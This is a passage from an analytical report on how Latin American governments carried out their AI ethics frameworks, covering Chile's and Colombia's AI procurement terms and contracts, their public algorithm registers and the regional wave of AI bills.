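Other regions have had similar trouble at different stages. South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, withdrew its draft national AI policy, so officials never had a final text to carry out. Rwanda adopted a policy that provided for a responsible-AI office, but the office was not operating. This is similar to Colombia's problem, although Rwanda is a low-income country with far less money.

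Critics have accused Morocco and Nigeria of regulatory mimicry, which is much the same as isomorphic mimicry. The accusation becomes fair once a government has had the time and money to build the institutions its rules depend on and has not built them.

India, a lower-middle-income country, has a better record of implementation, at least for hardware. In March 2024 its cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. One target was to make at least 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used for AI, available to researchers and companies. By late 2025 the number had passed 38,000. The programme had a budget, an office to run it and a measurable target. It also funds research on safe and trusted AI, including work on reducing bias and detecting deepfakes. This research may produce good tools, but as in Brazil and Colombia, the money went first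 to building capacity, and no ministry had to change a system because of it.

### Money, staff or political turnover

A lack of money probably explains some of the delay in building data infrastructure, but it doesn't explain the gaps that matter most for ethics. Brazil planned R$23 billion in investment and still did not name a body to answer for the results or publish a set of indicators, both of which cost very little. Colombia's late standards for inclusive AI should also have cost little, because the work was mainly consultation and drafting.

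Political turnover better explains why whole plans disappeared. The governments of Mexico and Argentina dropped documents that their predecessors had published just before leaving office. But Colombia's AI actions were late while the president who had approved them was still in office, and Brazil's drafters moved to another ministry in the middle of a presidential term. Chile and Uruguay kept their policies through changes of government as sharp as Mexico's. An election seems to end a plan mainly when the plan depends on the outgoing president's own staff.

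Staffing as an explanation fits more of the cases, if it includes who is in charge as well as the number of specialists. Uruguay had a permanent agency with a legal mandate. Colombia had an informal working group, Brazil had scattered responsibilities, and Mexico had a subcommittee that its next government could ignore. These differences also help explain the effect of turnover, because a permanent office can brief a new minister and present an old plan as unfinished work.

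The evidence for this explanation is only moderately strong. Uruguay and Chile are richer than the others, and Uruguay is small enough for one agency to know most of what the state is doing. A government that adopted a framework for show would also have little reason to fund a permanent office to enforce it, so a missing office may be a sign of weak commitment as much as a cause of failure. Colombia provides a partial test, because CONPES 4144 proposes both clearer authority and ways to verify ethical principles. If a later government funds these and the standards still do not appear, a shortage of staff will no longer be a good explanation.

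## Whether the principles reached government purchasing

Governments buy many of their AI systems from private suppliers. They can give voluntary ethics principles legal force by writing them into the contracts, since a supplier that ignores a contract may not get paid. Chile did this for about a year. In Colombia, the national procurement agency concluded in 2026 that the country's AI policies had not influenced how public bodies prepare their contracts.

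### From a principle to a contract

When a public body invites tenders, it publishes documents that describe what it wants to buy, how it will score bids and what the winner must deliver. A principle can appear in these documents as a contract clause, which creates an obligation, as an award criterion, which earns a bidder points, or as a deliverable, which the supplier must hand over, often as a condition of payment. The entries in this table are illustrative and do not come from any one tender.

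| Principle | Contract clause | Award criterion | Deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The supplier must test the model for bias | Points for experience in measuring and reducing bias | A report comparing the model's results for different groups |
| Transparency | The supplier must document the model and explain its results | Points for a model that officials can interpret | A sheet describing the data, the model and its limits |
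| Privacy | The supplier may use personal data only for this contract | Points for a data security plan | A study of the risks to personal data |

An award criterion affects the outcome only if at least two suppliers bid and the criterion carries enough weight to change the ranking. A contract clause binds the winning supplier even if no one else bid. A deliverable gives officials something to check, but someone at the agency has to read it and be willing to withhold payment if the work is poor.

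### Chile's pilots and standard terms

The action plan that accompanied Chile's 2021 AI policy included a regulatory framework for buying AI, training for purchasing officials, and work on how to apply ethical principles to purchases, according to *Best practices in procuring AI*, an article by the non-profit Open Contracting Partnership.

ChileCompra, the state's purchasing agency, developed the details with GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Over two years they reviewed existing standards, consulted purchasing officials, AI experts and companies, and tested their ideas on two real purchases. The National Health Fund wanted a model to improve its inspections and prevent fraud, and the Public Defender's Office wanted to measure the quality of the legal services it outsources. Both were good tests because a poor fraud model can lead inspectors to investigate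 innocent people, and a poor quality measure can penalise lawyers who take hard cases. The Open Contracting Partnership does not report how well either system worked.

ChileCompra issued standard bidding terms for data science and AI projects in December 2022. Kaye (2024), in *When Purchasing AI, Chile's Social Security and Medical Insurance Agency Grapples with …*, reports that the terms required a statistical analysis of fairness, a risk analysis, and documentation to help detect bias in the training data and the model. The terms applied to purchases such as user profiling, fraud detection and predictive models, according to the OECD's AI tools catalogue entry *Formato tipo de bases administrativas para la adquisición de proyectos de ciencia*. IDB Lab, the innovation arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, supported the work.

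*Administrative Basis for the Procurement of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects*, a Universidad de los Andes database entry on the procurement terms, lists them as mandatory and as covering every stage of a system's life, from planning to retirement. They are much more specific than a promise of fairness in a national strategy.

The terms were one of many templates, and ChileCompra's *Introducción a las Bases Tipo* (2024) explains how these work. ChileCompra drafts the administrative part of a tender, and the Comptroller General, who checks the legality of government decisions, approves it in advance. A public body then downloads the template, fills in the details of its purchase and invites bids. It still has to send its choice of supplier to the Comptroller for review. Using a template saves the buyer time and legal work, so agencies have a practical reason to use one whatever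 they think of its clauses.

Chilean officials also had a legal reason to use the standard terms. In a ruling that ChileCompra quotes, the Comptroller reasoned that officials must use standard terms where these exist because they have a duty to manage public resources efficiently. The rule applied equally to advertising campaigns and AI. General administrative law thus gave Chile's ethical requirements their force, without Congress having to pass a law on AI.

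### Why the terms disappeared

The dependence on general purchasing law also explains how Chile lost the terms. The president promulgated a reform of that law on 28 November 2023, according to the preamble of the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Decreto 661* (2025). The Diario Oficial's *Política de Compra Pública de Innovación 2025* (2025) lists better-quality spending, probity and a circular economy among the reform's stated purposes. In December 2023, ChileCompra revoked the AI terms and other templates to adapt them to the new law.

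Nothing suggests that ChileCompra objected to the ethical requirements or that suppliers lobbied against them. ChileCompra offered advice for AI rather than a template, but it had not abandoned templates in general. In January 2024 it was explaining to municipalities how to use them and preparing a new one for household waste collection.

The advice came in a directive, also issued in December 2023, that drew on the two pilots. ChileCompra suggested questions for buyers to ask at each stage, starting with whether AI suits the problem, and recommended that they check what data they have and how good it is. Despite the name, a ChileCompra directive is soft law. *Recomendaciones para la contratación de servicios en la nube*, ChileCompra's draft directive on cloud services, describes such documents as non-binding guidance for public bodies and suppliers.

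There is a reasonable case for advice over a fixed template. A fraud model and a chatbot need different tests, and the directive let buyers adapt the clauses to each project. ChileCompra also issued its terms within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so parts of them would probably have become outdated quickly. But an official who wants a bias test can no longer tell a reluctant finance department that the rules require one.

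ChileCompra updated the directive on 12 March 2026, more than two years after it withdrew the terms. The OECD's entry on *Public Procurement Directive No. 44/2026 for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2026) describes it as non-binding guidance for every method of purchase. It includes proposed clauses on algorithm audits, data protection impact assessments and information security, and it advises agencies to carry out ethical, legal and technical assessments before buying. The OECD expects the directive to lead to clearer tender documents and more audits, but it was four months old when the entry was written and had no results to report.

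In January 2026, Chile's tax service, the Servicio de Impuestos Internos, authorised the direct purchase of 11 business subscriptions to ChatGPT and 11 to Gemini. Award criteria are irrelevant in a direct purchase because there are no competing bids, and an agency buying 22 subscriptions has little power to demand a bias report from OpenAI or Google.

In February, by contrast, a tender for an AI pilot to handle complaints at Chile's education regulator included a section on responsible AI in its technical specifications. However, the contracting body was the OEI, an intergovernmental organisation of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries (OEI, *Pliego de Bases y Condiciones*, 2026), so the requirement may have come from the OEI's own practice rather than from Chilean guidance.

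### How many tenders used the terms

There is no published total of how often the terms were used in the year they were mandatory. Chile's social security superintendency, SUSESO, used them for two contracts. Kaye reports that government agencies used the terms but names only SUSESO. The OECD's catalogue lists no examples of their use, but this is weak evidence that they went unused because agencies would have had to submit examples themselves.

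Two is therefore a minimum, and the real number could be several times higher. ChileCompra built the template into its online purchasing platform, so it could probably produce a count. Researchers could then compare AI tenders from 2023 with those from the years before and after. That comparison would be the best available test of what the obligation achieved.

### The two contracts at SUSESO

SUSESO is the last administrative resort for people appealing decisions about paid medical leave. About 80 people there handled around 200,000 claims in 2023, roughly ten each per working day. Another 20,000 were waiting when Kaye interviewed Rodrigo Moya, who managed both AI projects. Moya said most claimants had lower incomes and might need the money for food and bills.

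One contract was to build a model to help process medical leave claims. The model uses gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier ones. The other contract was to audit a model that SUSESO already used for claims about mental illness caused by work, such as depression after harassment. The audit covered criteria including bias and transparency.

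The terms required evaluations of accuracy, transparency, explainability and bias, with the results documented in the deliverables. GobLab helped carry out the evaluations. For the medical leave model, its staff joined weekly meetings and discussed which variables the supplier should use for training. Moya said GobLab's transparency sheet and its tool for measuring bias were applied to both models.

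Moya complained mainly about how bids were scored. He called the template "rigid" and said it gave more weight to price and competition than to responsible AI. He would have preferred more weight on a supplier's experience in protecting data, reducing bias and explaining models.

Kaye does not give the percentages, but an example with invented numbers shows why they matter. Suppose price is worth 60 points, technical quality 30 and responsible AI 10, and the cheapest bid gets full marks for price while more expensive bids get proportionally fewer. Supplier A bids 50 million pesos and earns 4 of the 10 points for responsible AI. Supplier B bids 60 million and earns all 10. They tie on technical quality, and A gets 60 points for price to B's 50, so A wins by four points despite its poor score for responsible AI. If price were worth 50 points and responsible AI 20, B would win by just under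 four points.

The terms required whichever supplier won to test for bias. The weight given to price affects which supplier does the testing, and probably how well.

Despite these complaints, Moya thought the requirement had changed behaviour in three ways. It made suppliers analyse the impact of their systems and document the results. It helped persuade other units at SUSESO, such as those handling finance, that these criteria mattered. It also pushed Moya to spend time and money on ethics when deadlines and budgets were tight.

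This is the most direct evidence in the region that an ethical requirement changed what officials did, but it is one person's account. SUSESO was already working with GobLab, so it was probably more receptive than most agencies. But Moya also criticised the template freely, which makes his praise more believable.

The terms also gave no guidance on how officials and algorithms should share decisions, although Chile's AI policy calls for people and AI to work together. Moya worried that supporters of full automation could use a good fairness score to argue for removing human decision-makers. Claimants could then lose human review because of a test meant to protect them.

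### What the fairness measures show

The evaluations at SUSESO included two common measures, statistical parity difference and disparate impact ratio. Both compare how often two groups receive a favourable outcome. Suppose that a model recommends approving 60% of women's claims and 80% of men's:

Statistical parity difference = 60% − 80% = −20 percentage points

Disparate impact ratio = 60% ÷ 80% = 0.75

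Equal approval rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. Under a rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this model would need a closer look.

The ratio of two approval rates and the difference between them can give different impressions. With approval rates of 3% and 4%, the ratio is 0.75, but the difference is only one percentage point. The result also depends on which outcome the agency counts. If a model approves 90% of women's claims and 95% of men's, the approval ratio is close to equal, at about 0.95, but women are twice as likely to be refused (10% against 5%). An agency that decides on benefits should therefore compare refusals as well as approvals.

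Neither measure accounts for which claims deserved approval. One group may have a higher share of valid claims, so different approval rates could be correct. A model could also approve the same share of each group and still pick the wrong people in one of them. To distinguish these cases, the agency would have to compare error rates between groups, which requires reliable decisions to check the model against.

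Kaye does not report the scores for either SUSESO model, so we know that the agency had them tested for bias but not how they performed.

### Colombia's 54 contracts

Colombia's 2025 national AI policy, CONPES 4144, gave the procurement agency, Colombia Compra Eficiente, the job of writing legal guidelines for buying technology that includes AI. The agency's July bulletin, *Boletin Radar CP* (2026), presents a study meant to prepare for those guidelines.

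*Diagnóstico sobre la contratación pública de soluciones tecnológicas que incorporan inteligencia artificial* (Bonilla Prieto, Saavedra Castañeda and colleagues, 2026) reviews Colombia's AI policies, including the 2021 Ethical Framework, and concludes that they offer general guidance on adopting AI but do not directly affect how public bodies structure their contracts. A 2025 directive from two oversight bodies does require transparency clauses, but the researchers considered it insufficient to guide purchasing as well.

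This is strong evidence about the policies, because it comes from the agency responsible for public purchasing, but weaker evidence about the contracts. Bonilla Prieto and colleagues analysed the contracts' value, type and method of award, but did not report how many contained an ethics clause. Some officials may have added one on their own initiative.

The study found 54 contracts directly associated with AI between 2020 and 2025, worth 67,149 million pesos, or about $16 million. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

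| Year | Contracts | Value (million pesos) | Average per contract (million pesos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 7 | 2,512 | 359 |
| 2021 | 13 | 8,519 | 655 |
| 2022 | 11 | 16,619 | 1,511 |
| 2023 | 4 | 8,649 | 2,162 |
| 2024 | 12 | 11,176 | 931 |
| 2025 | 7 | 19,674 | 2,811 |
| Total | 54 | 67,149 | 1,244 |

(A chart in the same study gives slightly different values for 2020 and 2021, probably because someone mistyped two figures. The total would then be about 66,860 million pesos, which makes no practical difference.)

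Bonilla Prieto and colleagues attribute the rise in 2025 partly to the approval of CONPES 4144, but the table gives little support for this. The number of contracts fell from 12 to 7, and with so few, one or two large purchases could account for the higher total. Even if the policy led agencies to buy more AI, that would not mean they bought it more ethically.

The agency found the contracts by searching SECOP, Colombia's electronic procurement system, for terms such as "algorithms", "machine learning", "data mining" and "chatbots". This is a sensible start but can miss many contracts. An official may describe a system as "software" or "a platform" without mentioning AI, and a supplier may add AI features to a product after the sale. The agency also estimates that only about 40% of public contracting by value goes through electronic platforms, so the search may have missed other contracts,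 depending on how fully public bodies record them in SECOP.

The largest group of contracts left out of the 54 was 1,130 service contracts, which the agency counted separately because it regarded them mainly as a way to hire specialists. They were worth 764,000 million pesos, more than eleven times as much as the 54. They averaged about 676 million pesos each, or over $160,000, which is a lot for one person's services, so some may have been with firms that build systems.

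The search may also have caught contracts that involve little AI, since the study's examples include drones for mapping, blockchain and business intelligence software. So 54 is better read as the result of one definition than as a count of the AI systems the Colombian state has bought.

Some of the purchases were the kind that ethics frameworks are meant to guide. Local governments bought facial recognition to control access to public buildings, and the prosecution service bought tools to analyse mobile phone data. A clause on bias or privacy would clearly have been useful in both cases.

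Colombian agencies also rarely chose between competing suppliers. Direct awards made up 47.8% of the total value but only 11 of the 54 contracts. They averaged about 2,900 million pesos each, compared with about 820 million for the other contracts. Another 25% of the value came under special regimes, which let bodies such as public universities and state companies follow their own purchasing rules. Agencies made no significant use of open tendering, the general rule in Colombian law.

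The researchers blame the direct awards on a lack of legal guidance, though they also suggest that few suppliers may have had the necessary skills. Either way, an ethical award criterion could not have affected the largest purchases. If Colombia wants its principles to influence these purchases, it will need mandatory clauses and deliverables that apply even when there is only one supplier.

Bonilla Prieto and colleagues recommend clauses on risk, data protection, ethical use and auditing, and look to the European Union for a model. Their review of Chile covers a pending AI bill but not ChileCompra's terms. They write that the region's existing tools were not designed specifically for buying AI, which is wrong about Chile, a neighbouring country that had tried out mandatory clauses. The agency best placed to learn from that experience seems to have overlooked it. This fits Weyland's picture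 of officials who give most of their attention to one prominent foreign model.

### Two pilots in Brazil

The Colombian study describes two pilots in Brazil that used a World Economic Forum purchasing toolkit. São Paulo's metro used it when buying a model that predicts which sections of track need maintenance, and carried out an algorithmic impact assessment as part of the process. The city's Hospital das Clínicas, which had more than 60 separate systems and protocols, used the project to bring its data together and produced a plan for adopting AI.

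The metro pilot shows that a Brazilian public body can include an impact assessment in a real purchase. But the case was ethically easy, since a model that inspects rails is not used to decide who gets a benefit. The method also came from the Forum and its Brazilian centre, so the pilot is not evidence that Brazil's national AI strategy changed government purchasing.

### How much the frameworks changed

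The costs of Chile's standard terms were fairly modest. Moya spent time and money he might otherwise have saved, and suppliers had extra work, made harder because many were unfamiliar with ethical requirements. But the university supplied much of the expertise and a development bank supported the project, so the government did not bear the whole burden. Dozens of agencies probably could not have done the same checks without a laboratory like GobLab.

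The terms came 14 months after Chile published its AI policy in October 2021, but GobLab's Ethical Algorithms project dates from September 2020, according to Kaye's reference list. If the work began then, the policy can't have started it, although the government may have helped by including purchasing in its action plan. The OECD's principles are older than both the policy and the project.

The action plan is also better to cite than most documents, because it named AI purchasing as something to reform. Colombia's procurement agency has an equally clear instruction in CONPES 4144. So far, that instruction has led to a study of the problem, nearly seven years after the government first approved an AI policy and about five years after it published the Ethical Framework.

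Chile's mandatory terms lasted less than a year, even though the government did not change in that time. The advice has lasted longer, but the 2026 directive appeared the day after President Kast took office, so officials must have prepared it under Boric. The directive will have lasted if agencies are still using its clauses in a few years.

It is hardest to judge what agencies would have done without the requirement. Moya's account suggests that SUSESO would have paid less attention to bias, though its work with GobLab might have led to some of the same checks. There is no comparable evidence for other agencies. Chile's terms probably had a real effect at one agency while they were compulsory, and possibly at a few more.

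Chile probably got further than Colombia because its purchasing agency was involved earlier. ChileCompra worked on the terms from the pilots onwards and could include them in ordinary tenders. Colombia's procurement agency received its assignment only in 2025, after public bodies had signed most of the 54 contracts.

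## Whether governments disclose the algorithms they use

Nearly every AI ethics framework includes transparency, which is easier to check from outside than most other principles because anyone can see whether a ministry's website lists its automated systems. In Chile and Colombia, university researchers have found far more systems than official sources disclose. In 2025, only three of nine Chilean public bodies known to use such systems described them in the website section meant for this purpose.

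### How a register is compiled

Compiling an algorithm register starts with deciding which public bodies must report and which automated systems count. Each body then identifies its own systems and fills in a form for each. Either that body or a central office publishes the entries and keeps them up to date. Outsiders can instead build the list from public documents and information requests.

Few governments require their agencies to report how they use AI. Das and Guha cite an OECD survey of 36 countries, 35 of which used AI in at least one area of government. Only three had a mandatory list of uses, and another ten had a voluntary one.

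Even a well-kept list misses a lot. Norway's national inventory has 179 records, and a separate European collection has 65 for Norway, but Das and Guha could match only 48 records across the two lists. That was the best overlap among the eight pairs of lists they compared.

An entry can also lack information because the form has no field for it or because the agency left the field blank. The US register covers 21 of the 23 kinds of information in the comparison, but its fields are on average 54.9% complete. Argentina's covers five, and all are complete, though a high completion rate may only mean that a form is short. An average US entry contains about 11.5 kinds of information (21 × 0.549), more than twice as many as an Argentine one.

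### What the registers leave out

Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. They found 17 national sources, including seven in Latin America: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Uruguay. They excluded three from other regions because the data were not openly available. Adding two international collections gave them 16 registers to compare.

All 16 give a system's name and the organisation responsible, and 14 also describe the system and show whether it is running. Very few have fields for the information someone would need to challenge a decision.

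| Information | Registers with a field for it |
|---|---|
| How to appeal | United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
| Outside evaluation | France, United States |

None of the Latin American registers has any of these four fields. The OECD's transparency principle includes giving people enough information to challenge a harmful result, but someone refused a benefit could learn from these registers only that a system exists and roughly what it does. Colombia's 2021 framework went further and said each register entry should describe the project's ethical risks, but the Colombian inventory in the comparison has no field for them.

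Gutiérrez (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica en los Estados*, found 83 repositories of public algorithms worldwide, 75 of them active. The ten most common fields in these repositories include a system's purpose, its data sources and a contact address. Information on costs, purchasing, audits, results and effects is mostly missing.

Das and Guha found no significant convergence in designs over time and no clear grouping by region. This gives little support to the claim that governments copy one another, but the study compared forms, not decisions to have a register, and a government could take the idea from Amsterdam and then write its own form.

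The closest match, between Chile and Colombia, may not involve two governments, because Das and Guha accepted any countrywide list, whoever had compiled it. Chile does not seem to have had a central official register. Radio Nuevo Mundo's opinion piece *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025) still described one as a hope for the future. The Chilean entry is therefore probably the list kept by GobLab at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez.

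Researchers in the two countries certainly knew one another's work. Arriagada and Garrido (2024), both at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, wrote recommendations for governments in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*. They did so as part of an international project co-led by Juan David Gutiérrez, who runs the Colombian count at Universidad de los Andes. A researcher trying to establish diffusion would look for this kind of contact, but it connects universities rather than ministries.

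### Chile's count and the Transparency Council

In 2019, before Chile had an AI policy, GobLab requested information about seven automated systems and received one complete answer, according to its director, Hermosilla (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*.

In 2021 GobLab UAI carried out a national study with the Transparency Council, the autonomous body that oversees Chile's access-to-information law. The study, *Transparencia algorítmica en el sector público*, covered simple rule-based algorithms as well as AI. More than 280 public bodies voluntarily sent information, and the researchers identified 92 systems. According to Hermosilla's summary, 78% of the systems used personal data, and agencies' websites had no information about 80% of them.

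Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina's *Informe nacional de Chile* places the 92 systems in 54 institutions, although the Council's figure is 42. It also reports that some agencies denied using systems that the press or official channels had publicised. It attributes these denials to ignorance rather than concealment, since officials had no shared definition of an automated decision system.

By 2024 GobLab's count had reached 117. Some of the increase may come from better searching, and the starting point is uncertain because Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina also give a figure of 50 for 2021. Researchers knew how much funding a system had received in only 28.7% of cases.

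Because there was no common way to disclose these systems, the Consejo para la Transparencia (2024) issued recommendations. They apply to any computer system that supports or replaces an official's decision, whether or not it uses AI, but exclude pilots and systems still in development. The Consejo recommends that each agency add a section called "algorithmic transparency" to its website and update it monthly. There, the agency should list the systems that affect people's rights or their access to benefits and services, and explain where it uses each one and how it works. The Consejo also said that technical complexity is not a legal ground for secrecy.

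The recommendations are voluntary. In its guide for agencies, the Consejo para la Transparencia contrasts them with its binding "general instructions" and allows agencies to start by publishing only some of their systems.

About a year later, in September 2025, the Council ran two checks on how well this had worked (Consejo para la Transparencia, *Evaluación Transparencia Algorítmica*, 2026). Staff posing as members of the public sent information requests to 18 bodies that seemed to use algorithms for benefits or services. They also looked at every central government body that had opened the new section, and one regional government.

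| Date | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GobLab and Council study | 92 systems |
| 2024 | GobLab count | 117 systems |
| March 2025 | Council letter to 1,254 public bodies | 20 central government bodies said they used such systems |
| September 2025 | Council requests to 18 bodies | 10 bodies reported 14 systems, one no longer in use |
| September 2025 | Council check of website sections | 3 bodies had published 6 systems |

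GobLab's list of 117 systems includes some outside central government and some that the recommendations may not cover, so it is a poor baseline for the six published systems. A fairer comparison is with the nine bodies that told the Council they had a system in use. Three had published their systems and six had not opened the section. Another seven bodies, five of them in the public works ministry, had opened it but listed nothing. Most of the seven stated that they had no such systems. That may well be true, but it is weak evidence of willingness to disclose, because a body with no systems has nothing to reveal.

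### What the algorithms decide

One of the published systems calculates the socio-economic rating of Chilean households. The government uses it in 21 benefits, programmes and procedures, including school meals and scholarships for indigenous pupils. Other systems help assign school places and polling stations, process claims for paid medical leave, and administer maternity benefits.

The Council did not ask recipients what they knew. Some of these algorithms are publicly known, such as the one for school admissions, which ranks applicants partly by random number and has been debated in public. But someone whose medical leave claim was refused would have found no algorithmic transparency section on the websites of the National Health Fund or SUSESO, which both use algorithms in handling such claims.

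SUSESO's record is surprising because it was the agency that had used Chile's ethical purchasing terms for two contracts. It refused to release the manual for a system that the Council's annex identifies as the medical leave model. It also mentioned a final report on that model but did not attach it. The purchasing terms had required the supplier to document its tests for bias, but the agency did not publish that documentation.

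Agencies may have good reason to keep some details secret. If a benefits agency reveals exactly what triggers an inspection, people can use that information to avoid one. But this does not explain why an agency would fail to disclose that a system exists or what it is for.

Other failures look more like poor record-keeping. The agricultural development institute said it was still working out whether it had any automated decision systems. The science undersecretariat could not supply any documents about its "open data robot" because the minister's staff had developed it and then left office in March 2022. Even the undersecretariat's ministry, which was responsible for the national AI policy, had not kept the records that transparency requires.

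Agencies also disagreed about definitions. Hospital del Salvador replied that "Laura", a virtual assistant that contacts patients and manages waiting lists, was not a decision system. The Council's guide had used Laura's contract as an example of how to disclose such a system. The hospital's view is defensible if doctors alone decide who gets treated, but an agency that interprets the definition narrowly can leave a system off its list without breaking any rule.

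### Colombia's official lists and the university's count

Colombian public bodies have had a more explicit obligation to disclose. According to the Chilean evaluation, a 2022 decree set four duties of algorithmic transparency for national and local bodies. Two oversight bodies, the Procuraduría General de la Nación and the Defensoría del Pueblo, added to these duties in *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025). Official disclosures have nevertheless remained scattered, and the fullest list comes from a university.

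*Report of AI Repositories v. 2.0* (Gutiérrez, Castellanos-Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) counts 400 automated decision systems in the Colombian public sector, 355 of them active. About 63% use AI, and the rest automate routine office tasks with fixed rules. The researchers found public information on who funded the system in 13% of cases, on its cost in 28% and on its results in 23%. The share of systems with public cost information is almost the same in Chile.

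An earlier mapping presented at Universidad Externado (2023) identified 113 systems from more than 300 sources. It must have missed many that were already running or on trial, because new systems alone cannot account for the later report's count, which is more than three times as high only two years on. The later report puts the fastest growth in 2020–2022, at an average of 55 new systems a year, or about 165 in all.

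There are two ways to compare the university's count with official information:

- **Contracts:** Colombia's procurement agency found 31 AI contracts for 2020–2022, against the university's 165 or so new systems. If AI's share of those was the usual 63%, about 104 of them used it, more than three times the number of contracts. Part of the difference comes from systems that agencies built themselves and from service contracts that the procurement agency counted separately.
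- **Stage of development:** In the Colombian inventory that Das and Guha analysed, 65.5% of the records were for systems still in development. In the university's list, 76% of the systems were already in operation. The inventory is therefore almost certainly a different list, probably an official one, and a citizen who relied on it would get the impression that the state was mostly still experimenting.

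The university has also extended its search to the rest of the region. By 2026 Gutiérrez had recorded 929 AI systems in Latin America and the Caribbean, 721 of them in operation. Of those in operation, 294 (41%) were in public safety or justice, where a mistake can lead to wrongful detention and agencies often have legal grounds for withholding details.

### Who did the work

Universities did most of the searching in both countries. In Colombia, Universidad de los Andes funds the project itself. The state helped more in Chile, where its research agency paid for part of GobLab's work. Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable* describes two ministries launching GobLab's transparency sheet and bias-measurement tool. The sheet has 44 questions for an agency to answer about a system. GobLab's current project to expand these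 tools ends in November 2027, so this work depends partly on temporary funding.

University researchers can find systems that an agency has overlooked or prefers not to mention, but they cannot force the agency to release its records. The Transparency Council has more authority because it rules on complaints when agencies refuse information requests. Even so, five of the 18 bodies in the Council's test gave incomplete answers and another replied late.

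The evidence that Chile's AI policy prompted this work is weak. GobLab sent its first requests two years before the government published the policy. The Council cites the policy and UNESCO's recommendation in the preamble to its own recommendations, but it also cites a law on platform workers and a digital trade agreement with New Zealand and Singapore. The evidence for the 2021 study's influence is stronger, since Arancibia Madriaga and González Espina name its findings as one of the reasons for the Council's recommendations.

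The 2008 access-to-information law probably mattered more than either. It created the Council, empowered it to make recommendations, and gave citizens the right to request documents. When the Council announced its test results, its president, Natalia González, cited the constitution, which makes the state's decisions and procedures public. She argued that using an algorithm does not change that. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026) carried her statement.

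Colombia's framework is more likely to have had an influence, because it proposed a register in 2021 and the government put some of its contents into the 2022 decree. But Colombia also had an access-to-information law, and three years after the decree, researchers still could not find the cost of most systems.

Chile could provide a better test of whether binding rules work. Hermosilla's presentation includes a pilot of a general instruction on algorithmic transparency. The Council's general instructions are binding, but in 2024 it approved voluntary recommendations instead. If the Council later makes disclosure compulsory, researchers can check whether more than three of the nine bodies that had systems in use in 2025 publish them.

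## Whether the principles led to binding law

Supporters of AI ethics frameworks often present them as preparation for law. Guío Español, for example, expected Colombia's voluntary principles to build up evidence for later rules. Critics suspect that governments publish principles to put off legislating. If the supporters are right, countries with early frameworks should have legislated sooner than others and built on those frameworks, whereas the critics' view implies that they legislated later or not at all.

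The timing of AI laws in Latin America supports the critics less than it first seems to. Peru passed the region's first AI law almost three years before it approved a national strategy, but that law requires very little. Brazil, Chile and Colombia all had AI policies by 2021 and still had no general AI law in late 2026, though their legislators had reasons for delay that had nothing to do with ethics frameworks.

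### 716 rules and proposals

Gutiérrez and Hurtado (2026), in *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe*, counted 716 legal instruments on AI in 23 countries and territories up to 3 July 2026. The count includes both binding rules and proposals such as bills. Of these, 113 had been approved, 165 had been shelved, 423 were pending and 15 had some other status.

Of the instruments that were either approved or shelved, 41% were approved. The rate for bills is probably lower, because 72 of the 716 instruments came from governments, courts or autonomous bodies, which can often adopt a rule without a vote in Congress. If all 72 were approved, only 41 of the 113 approved instruments would have come from legislatures.

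The most common type, with 268 instruments, deals with AI in one specific area, such as criminal or labour law. Another 109 are general AI laws or bills, and 166 are mainly about something else but have a substantial part on AI. Gutiérrez and Hurtado conclude from this that the boom is not superficial. That fairly describes the content of the texts, but a member of Congress can introduce a bill with almost no effort, so a pending bill is about as weak a sign of a country's intentions as a published framework. Gutiérrez himself doubts that legislatures have the "bandwidth" to discuss so many proposals seriously. Another 91 instruments authorise the use of AI in fields such as health and justice, so they may lead to more AI systems without controlling them.

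Five countries account for 85% of the bills: Brazil (212), Mexico (126), Colombia (101), Argentina (95) and Peru (73). Mexico and Argentina are among them although their governments let their AI strategies lapse, while Chile and Uruguay, which kept theirs, are not. This suggests that legislators don't need a lasting strategy to start proposing bills. It doesn't show that such a strategy discourages legislation, because larger countries tend to produce more bills of every kind.

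### Generative AI as the trigger

More than 80% of the 716 instruments date from 2023 or later. Between 2007 and 2022, no year had more than 38 new ones. There were 156 in 2023, 216 in 2024 and 206 in 2025.

The regional total at least quadrupled in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This sudden jump suggests that legislators were responding to the same event. Most of the region's first frameworks appeared between 2018 and 2021, and if they had led to law, the numbers should have started rising soon afterwards, at different times in different countries.

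The subjects of recent laws and bills also fit this explanation. In July 2026, 128 of Chile's deputies voted to give initial approval to a bill against deepfakes, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados aprobaron en general proyecto que regula la IA* (2026). Peru made the use of AI an aggravating factor in several crimes in April 2025, and Brazil's electoral court issued rules on generative AI in campaigns in 2024. The early frameworks were mostly about automated decisions, such as who gets a benefit, and contained little about faked voices and videos.

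The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of the wave of AI bills better than the European Union's AI Act does, but the Act explains much of their content. Adopted in 2024, the Act bans a few uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, and leaves most others alone. Danielle Zaror of Universidad de Chile, one of two speakers at the seminar that Gutiérrez and Hurtado summarise, described a "regulatory anxiety" among authorities who felt pressed to act after the European law. But the European Commission's proposal had been public for more than a year and a half by the end of 2022 without setting off a wave of bills. ChatGPT can't explain Brazil's early start, since the Senate there set up a commission of jurists to draft AI legislation in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

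Generative AI also prompted Chile to revise the ethics part of its AI policy. A country could therefore have new principles and new bills in the same years without either causing the other.

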